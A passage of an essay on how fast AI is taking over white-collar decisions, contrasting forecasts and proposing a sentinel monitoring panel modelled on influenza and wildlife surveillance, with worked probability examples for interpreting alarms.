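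The researchers say employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying people off. This could partly explain why so few firms report cuts, since a manager who doesn't replace someone who leaves may not think of it as an effect of AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

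The decline of 700,000 actually happened, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. Extending the 2005–2019 trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. If annual growth had been about 0.7 percentage points lower after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole gap.

The doubts about the fall in young developers' jobs apply here too. The researchers themselves mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the decline started in spring 2023, when few firms used AI. The finding is good evidence that white-collar hiring is weak, but weaker evidence that the changes in software and customer service have spread to other office work.

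### Will institutions slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the rest of the economy will take decades to change. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on this work, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

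Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged buildings and jobs around many small motors. Hospitals and courts may also need to rearrange their work, and they have to satisfy regulators.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to advance much faster than this history suggests. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

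If general AI systems can do much of the work of their own adoption, lags from the early sectors could be badly misleading about later ones. Translation software could only translate, so every other kind of work had to wait for its own product. A general system could use a law firm's existing programs, learn its procedures and do much of the reorganising itself. Copywriting is some evidence for this, because one general model spread to many kinds of writing at once.

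Recent forecasting records support the AI Futures Project's view of what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's own earlier scenario, AI 2027, was also slightly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and later raised this to about 75%.

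But the new dates depend heavily on a single report, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and could change again. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI speed-up as large as the one the group now infers was below 4% even in its most aggressive model.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better record on adoption so far, given how few firms fully automate decisions. On their view, AI use will keep spreading over the next few years while doctors and lawyers keep most decisions, and more people's work will consist of supervising AI. If use among US firms kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year, as it did in the past year, half of them would be using AI by late 2029. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box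 in 2025–26. Coding agents that work unattended for 11 hours come close to this in one field, though one with automatic tests.

On the faster view, there will be a sharp break, possibly within two years. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic that include the loss of up to one in five US white-collar jobs in four years. Burning Glass counts 31.9 million such jobs, so the loss would be up to about 1.6 million a year, eight times the average since April 2023.

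The two views are less opposed than they sound, because a sector may not automate as soon as it can. A system that can do all white-collar work could exist at the end of 2027 while most hospitals still require a doctor's signature in 2029. The disagreement is about how long that gap would last. In the ten-sector example, suppose such a system arrived in year 10 and let every unfinished sector hand over half of its decisions within three years. The average would then be 10.8 years. The early observer's estimate of 6 years would still be too short, but an estimate of 21.1 years, based on how long these sectors would have taken without the new system, would be almost twice the average.

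## Designing a monitoring panel on the model of disease and wildlife surveillance

Health officials and ecologists usually decide what they want to know, then choose places or animals to watch and, at their best, check whether they chose well. Nobody chose trading, translation or software development as sentinels. These sectors automated early for reasons specific to each, and people drew lessons from them afterwards. The methods used in disease and wildlife surveillance could improve the evidence on AI delegation, although some are poorly suited to it.

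### How an influenza sentinel network works

Because no country can test everyone who has a cough, many track influenza through a few clinics and hospitals that all report in the same way. The World Health Organization's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013) explains how to run such a network.

Suppose a clinic serves 20,000 people, and 60 of them come in one week with symptoms that fit WHO's case definition for outpatients. The definition requires a measured fever of at least 38°C, a cough, and onset within the last ten days. Other viruses cause the same symptoms, so the clinic swabs every fifth patient, 12 in all, to test for influenza. If three test positive, about a quarter of the 60 patients, or 15, probably had influenza, which is a rate of 75 cases per 100,000 people served.

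This figure leaves out everyone who stayed at home, and 12 swabs are very few. But WHO intends the definition to show trends, not to find every case. The trend will be about right if the clinic misses a similar share of cases each week.

Swabbing every fifth patient also limits bias. Some networks test the first two patients of the day, but people who come early may differ from those who come in the evening. Doctors who choose whom to swab tend to pick small children, the elderly and people with other illnesses.

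WHO's main criteria for choosing a surveillance site are feasibility and representativeness. A feasible site has motivated staff, reliable reporting, a way to transport specimens and long-term funding. A representative site treats the general public, which rules out a diabetes clinic. There is no ideal number of sites, but WHO advises countries to start with one or a few and add more only if those work well, because a small amount of good data is more useful than a lot of poor data.

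*Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how Indonesia applied this advice to its 2,165 hospitals. The selection team first kept 50 public hospitals that had already taken part in similar monitoring. It dropped those with a poor record of reporting fully and on time, which left 20. It then picked the best performers from five regions, eight in all, and visited them. Managers at two were unwilling to take part.

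That left six hospitals, which was also the number the health ministry could afford for three years at about $40,000 each per year. Monitoring visits and review meetings took nearly half of this money, more than twice as much as handling and testing specimens. Indonesia had just closed two larger networks, partly because some of their sites did very little.

The six hospitals aren't a random sample, since all are public and had reported fairly reliably before. This probably matters little for detecting the start of flu season, but it could matter much more in a study of AI, because companies with tidy records and willing managers may also supervise their software best.

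### Canaries, chickens and students' friends

*Daphnia as a Sentinel Species for Environmental Health Protection* (Abdullahi, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives three principles behind miners' use of canaries: the animal is more sensitive to the danger than people are, shares their environment, and reacts in a way people can easily see. Mice served the same purpose. *Progress in State Medicine*, an early medical report, describes their use after carbon monoxide overcame 19 of 30 men in the Snaefell mine. A mouse reacted much sooner than a man, and about twice as fast as a rat.

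Health officials use chickens to watch for mosquito-borne viruses such as West Nile. Ramírez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for the proverbial needle in a haystack*, explain that a suitable animal attracts the mosquitoes, catches the virus and develops antibodies, but seldom becomes seriously ill. In Los Angeles, researchers kept ten hens at each of six sites and took blood every two weeks, according to *Antecedent Avian Immunity Limits Tangential Transmission of West Nile Virus to Humans*. They replaced hens after five or more in a flock developed antibodies, presumably because a new infection can't be detected in a hen that already has them.

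Chickens used as sentinels in some parts of the United States developed antibodies to West Nile virus only after people had begun to fall ill, as Ramírez and colleagues report. Dead birds gave an earlier warning in the New York outbreak of 1999, often appearing up to three months before human cases. Officials therefore have to compare the dates of the animal and human cases, because a plausible biological link doesn't guarantee an early warning.

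Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tested whether some people could serve as sentinels for others. They tracked influenza at Harvard College in autumn 2009 among a random sample of 319 of the 6,650 undergraduates and among 425 students whom members of that sample had named as friends.

The friends should fall ill sooner because people with many friends are more likely to be named by someone, and an infection that passes from person to person tends to reach them earlier. If students have μ friends on average, with variance σ², the friends of randomly chosen students have μ + σ²/μ friends on average. For example, if half the students have two friends and half have ten, the mean is 6 and the variance is 16, so the named friends average 6 + 16/6, or about 8.7.

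The outbreak among the friends ran 13.9 days ahead of the outbreak in the random group when measured by medical staff's diagnoses, but only 3.2 days ahead when measured by students' self-reported symptoms. Christakis and Fowler warn that the lead could also differ for another disease or population. Students' ratings of their own popularity gave no significant lead, so asking people whether they were well connected would not have worked.

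Without the random group, a rise in illness among the friends could have meant either that they were falling ill earlier than everyone else or that the whole college was falling ill at once.

### The dispute over indicator species

Ecologists can't count every species in a forest, so they often count one and use it to judge how others are doing. *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Common and Rare Leaf-Litter Frogs* notes that about as many studies support this practice as find no consistent relationship.

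Lindenmayer, Barton and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Assessment and Comparison of Species-Based and Habitat-Based Surrogates*, used 30 years of data from Australian forests to test whether counts of an indicator species, the endangered Leadbeater's possum, could predict the numbers of two other tree-dwelling marsupials. The possum count seemed to be a useful predictor in some of the data, but not after they accounted for the number of large trees with hollows. All these animals nest in hollows, so they tended to live in the same places. Counting the trees gave better predictions and cost less.

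David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens, two of the ecologists who did this work, have argued that measuring the thing of interest directly is sometimes better than using an indicator. Anyone who relies on an indicator has to show where, when and why it tracks the thing of interest, and few researchers do. But people can directly measure only a small part of a forest, and they may choose the wrong part.

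The same argument applies to AI. Someone who wants to know how many benefit refusals are automated today should examine benefits offices, not call centres. Call centres are useful as sentinels only if changes there predict later changes in benefits offices.

### Warning of a change and estimating its size

A sentinel for early warning can be unlike the population as long as people know how the two are linked and have tested that link. For example, a flock of hens can give a town useful warning of a virus, even though finding antibodies in 30% of the hens doesn't mean that 30% of the town has had it. To estimate a level, a sentinel has to resemble the population or differ from it in ways that people can measure and correct for.

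In its standards for routine networks, WHO also separates routine monitoring from the rapid detection of new strains, which depends on people reporting unusual events immediately. The routine data show what a normal season looks like, so that officials can judge how severe an unusual one is.

Many of the mistakes people made about early-automating sectors came from confusing a warning with an estimate. Google's figure of 75% AI-generated code may be a warning to law firms that AI will soon draft many of their contracts, but it doesn't show what share AI drafts now or will draft in five years.

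### A panel for AI delegation

A monitoring panel for AI needs some sectors that change early, some that change late, and some in between, where an early warning can be tested before the late sectors change. The sectors below are examples, and their order is a guess that the panel would have to test.

| Group | Sector | Decision to count | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Software | Accepting a code change | Warning |
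| Early | Customer service | Refusing a refund | Warning |
| Middling | Insurance | Rejecting a claim | First test of the warning |
| Middling | Hiring | Rejecting an applicant | First test of the warning |
| Late | Benefits offices | Refusing a benefit | Outcome to predict |
| Late | Hospitals | Discharging a patient | Outcome to predict |

The panel should also include a random sample of employers from the whole economy. Like the random students in Christakis and Fowler's study, they would serve as a comparison group, showing whether the early sectors are ahead and how common delegation is overall.

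Order placement in stock trading would no longer make a good sentinel because algorithms already place most orders, just as a hen that already has antibodies can't reveal a new infection. The panel could watch the choice of investments instead. Software has a different problem, because AI that writes code also helps to build better AI. Ramírez and colleagues describe a similar problem with pigs, which can warn of Japanese encephalitis but also multiply the virus and raise the risk to people.

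Every sector would use the same case definition. A decision could count as delegated if it meets three conditions:

- It settles a particular case, such as one refund or one insurance claim.
- People settled cases of that kind in a fixed base year, such as 2022.
- The software's answer took effect without a person examining the evidence first.

The base year keeps out the billions of automated checks on posts that no person would have read. It also leaves out new kinds of decisions that AI has made from the start, so the panel should count those separately.

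The panel should define examining the evidence as something an auditor can check, such as opening the claimant's documents. It should record fully automated decisions separately from those that someone approved without opening anything. Otherwise an insurer could lower its figure by paying an employee to click "approve". Platforms already interpret "partially automated" in incompatible ways, so the definition needs worked examples.

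An insurer that decides 80,000 claims a quarter could estimate the share decided automatically by examining every 200th claim, or 400 in all. If half of the decisions were automated, the estimate would usually be within five percentage points of the true share. The sample has to include approved claims as well as rejected ones, because the automated share of rejections would be a poor guide to the automated share of all claims.

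Auditors can use the same sample to check whether people still have authority over the claims they examine. They could record how long each review took and whether software had already removed some options. They could also plant errors and count how many staff catch. A yearly check could cover other parts of authority, such as who can change the rules and whether the office can run for a day without the software. The panel would track jobs through hours and pay, including those of subcontractors and freelancers.

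These measures need regular checks. *Strategy to Enhance Influenza Surveillance Worldwide* (Ortiz, Sotomayor and colleagues, 2009) recommends tracking how promptly and completely each site reports, and auditing medical records to see whether sites have missed cases or counted ones that don't fit the definition. A legal duty to report, like the one in the DSA, would make an AI panel less dependent on volunteers, but the panel would still need audits.

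Definitions will sometimes have to change. WHO recommends comparing old and new methods over an overlapping period before dropping the old one. When the US Census Bureau reworded its AI question in November 2025, it could have asked half of the firms the old version and half the new one for a few months to separate the effect of the wording from real growth.

Finally, the panel's operators should publish their predictions before the data arrive. They might define an alarm as customer-service staff catching fewer than half of planted errors for two consecutive quarters. They could then predict that benefits offices will delegate more than 30% of refusals within five years. If the early sectors repeatedly produce false alarms, or no alarm before a real change, the operators should replace those sectors.

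### What existing sources measure

The Anthropic Economic Index is probably the closest existing source to such a panel. It uses records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so it doesn't rely only on self-reports. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) measures something close to delegation by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for AI agents, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. For writing a blog post, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but only a single instruction in Claude Code, a difference that employment data would not show.

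But the rating describes a conversation and doesn't show whether any decision made in it took effect. The person who asked for the blog post may have rewritten it or never published it. The Index also covers only one company's products. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that translators' and interpreters' work made up 0.71% of Claude use, although translation was automated early. An agency that uses specialised translation software wouldn't appear in the data.

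Anthropic added a survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their Claude use. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employment. Giving their answers less weight would correct the mix of occupations, but a builder who often uses Claude may still be quite unlike other builders.

Changes in method also make trends hard to read. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' use through its developer interface as automation, against about half of use on the Claude website. By the following spring, the automation share in the developer data had fallen sharply, but PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Someone who saw only the drop could have concluded that businesses were taking work back from AI.

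The June survey also found that people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, but early adopters would also be content if the gradual disempowerment argument were correct, so their optimism doesn't show that delegation is safe.

In Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company could also be a sentinel, or "leading indicator", for the economy. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior technical jobs also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

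Anthropic is unusually exposed to AI delegation, as a canary in a mine is to gas, but nobody has yet shown that other companies follow it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) allows a rough comparison through interviews at 58 companies, all of them Claude customers. People there described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits the pattern at Anthropic. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether companies that used less AI were also hiring less.

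*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard aimed more directly at gradual disempowerment. It aims to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news. Its scope is much wider than the Index's, which is useful because people could lose influence over the state or culture while their jobs stayed the same. However, the indicators aren't comparable just because they appear together, and someone still has to specify which change in which indicator would count as an alarm and what it would predict. News is an especially weak signal, since coverage can grow simply because journalists have become more interested.

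### How much an alarm should change the forecast

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that benefits offices will delegate more than 30% of refusals to AI within five years, and the panel's customer-service alarm then sounds. Assume the alarm sounds in 80% of cases where such a change follows and in 30% of cases where it doesn't.

In 100 such situations, the change would follow in 20, and the alarm would sound in 16 of them. It would also sound in 24 of the other 80. The change would therefore follow 16 of the 40 alarms, so its probability doubles from 20% to 40% when the alarm sounds, but it is still more likely not to happen.

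A second alarm, perhaps from software, might be equally reliable. If the two are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely, both would sound in 64% of true cases and 9% of false ones. When both sound, the probability rises from 40% to 64%. If both alarms always respond to the same cause, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 40%.

| What the panel shows | Probability of the change |
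|---|---|
| No alarm data yet | 20% |
| One alarm | 40% |
| Two independent alarms | 64% |
| Two alarms that always sound together | 40% |
| Two alarms, where the second copies the first half the time | 48% |
| One alarm, while an independent one stays silent | 16% |

A second alarm loses most of its benefit if it partly depends on the first. If it copies the first alarm half the time and is otherwise independent, two alarms raise the probability only to 48%.

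The panel should publish every sector's result, including those without an alarm. An alarm in one sector and none in another lowers the probability slightly, to 16%. Even when no change is coming, at least one of ten independent sectors will show an alarm 97% of the time, so a journalist who checks all ten and writes only about alarms will almost always have one to report.

### Sectors that use the same AI models

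Sectors that seem unrelated may depend on the same AI company. Klarna's customer-service assistant and Albania's AI minister both run on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI released an update that made its models' answers more persuasive, reviewers in both places might start to miss more errors in the same month. A panel that counted the two increases as independent warnings would overstate the evidence for an economy-wide problem.

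Alarms with a shared cause may still be right, because a better model may affect benefits offices next. But together they are evidence of only one development. Similarly, the number of hollow trees explained what the possum count had seemed to explain. The panel should therefore measure the likely common cause directly by tracking what the leading models can do and what they cost. Analysts can then test whether the early sectors add anything to the forecast.

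Each site should also record which model it uses and when the model changes. If alarms cluster after updates from one company, analysts should count them as roughly one alarm. Alarms are more likely to be independent if they come at different times from sites with different models, laws and managers, though companies can still copy one another.

Combining different kinds of measurement also helps. *Epidemiologic and environmental characterization of the Re-emergence of St. Louis Encephalitis Virus* reports that in some California counties between 2015 and 2020, chickens showed signs of the virus in years when no mosquito samples tested positive, and the reverse also happened. Testing only chickens or only mosquitoes would have missed some activity. Payroll records and planted errors could complement each other in the same way, since a faulty payroll series wouldn't affect how many planted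 errors staff catch.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike chickens whose blood is tested for disease surveillance, companies may change their behaviour because they are being monitored. A bank that expects regulators to punish a high automated share could have employees open each file for a few seconds so that its decisions don't count as automated, while a company that sells AI might exaggerate how much it has automated. Disease records have a similar problem. WHO warns that reimbursement can influence which diagnosis codes doctors use, which changes the recorded trend without any change in illness.

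Planted errors are harder to game than a form, at least if staff can't recognise them. Payroll and court records also help because companies produce them for other purposes. Keeping each company's results confidential would give it less reason to manipulate them, but would make the panel harder for the public to check. None of this removes the problem entirely, because a company that does badly in the test may retrain its staff. That would be good for its customers, but its results would no longer show what happens at companies that nobody tests.

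The lack of past cases is harder to fix. Influenza returns regularly, so officials can compare each season with earlier ones. No economy has yet delegated most of its decisions to AI, so there is no record from which to calculate the 80% and 30% in the example. Both are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the false alarm rate were 60% instead of 30%, an alarm would raise the probability only from 20% to 25%.

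Researchers could partly test the panel on smaller changes by checking, country by country, whether alarms in customer service came before delegation in insurance. They would need many cases, because if an alarm sounded before eight out of ten real changes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Ten countries that use the same AI models would also provide less evidence than ten independent cases. And a link between customer service and insurance might not extend to courts.

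The 2009 influenza pandemic is a reason to start collecting data before such tests are possible. According to WHO, most countries had no established monitoring of severe respiratory illness at the time, so they struggled to compare the pandemic with earlier seasons. Benefits offices and hospitals are in a similar position now. If nobody measures how their staff make decisions before AI takes over many of those decisions, later observers won't know how much has changed.
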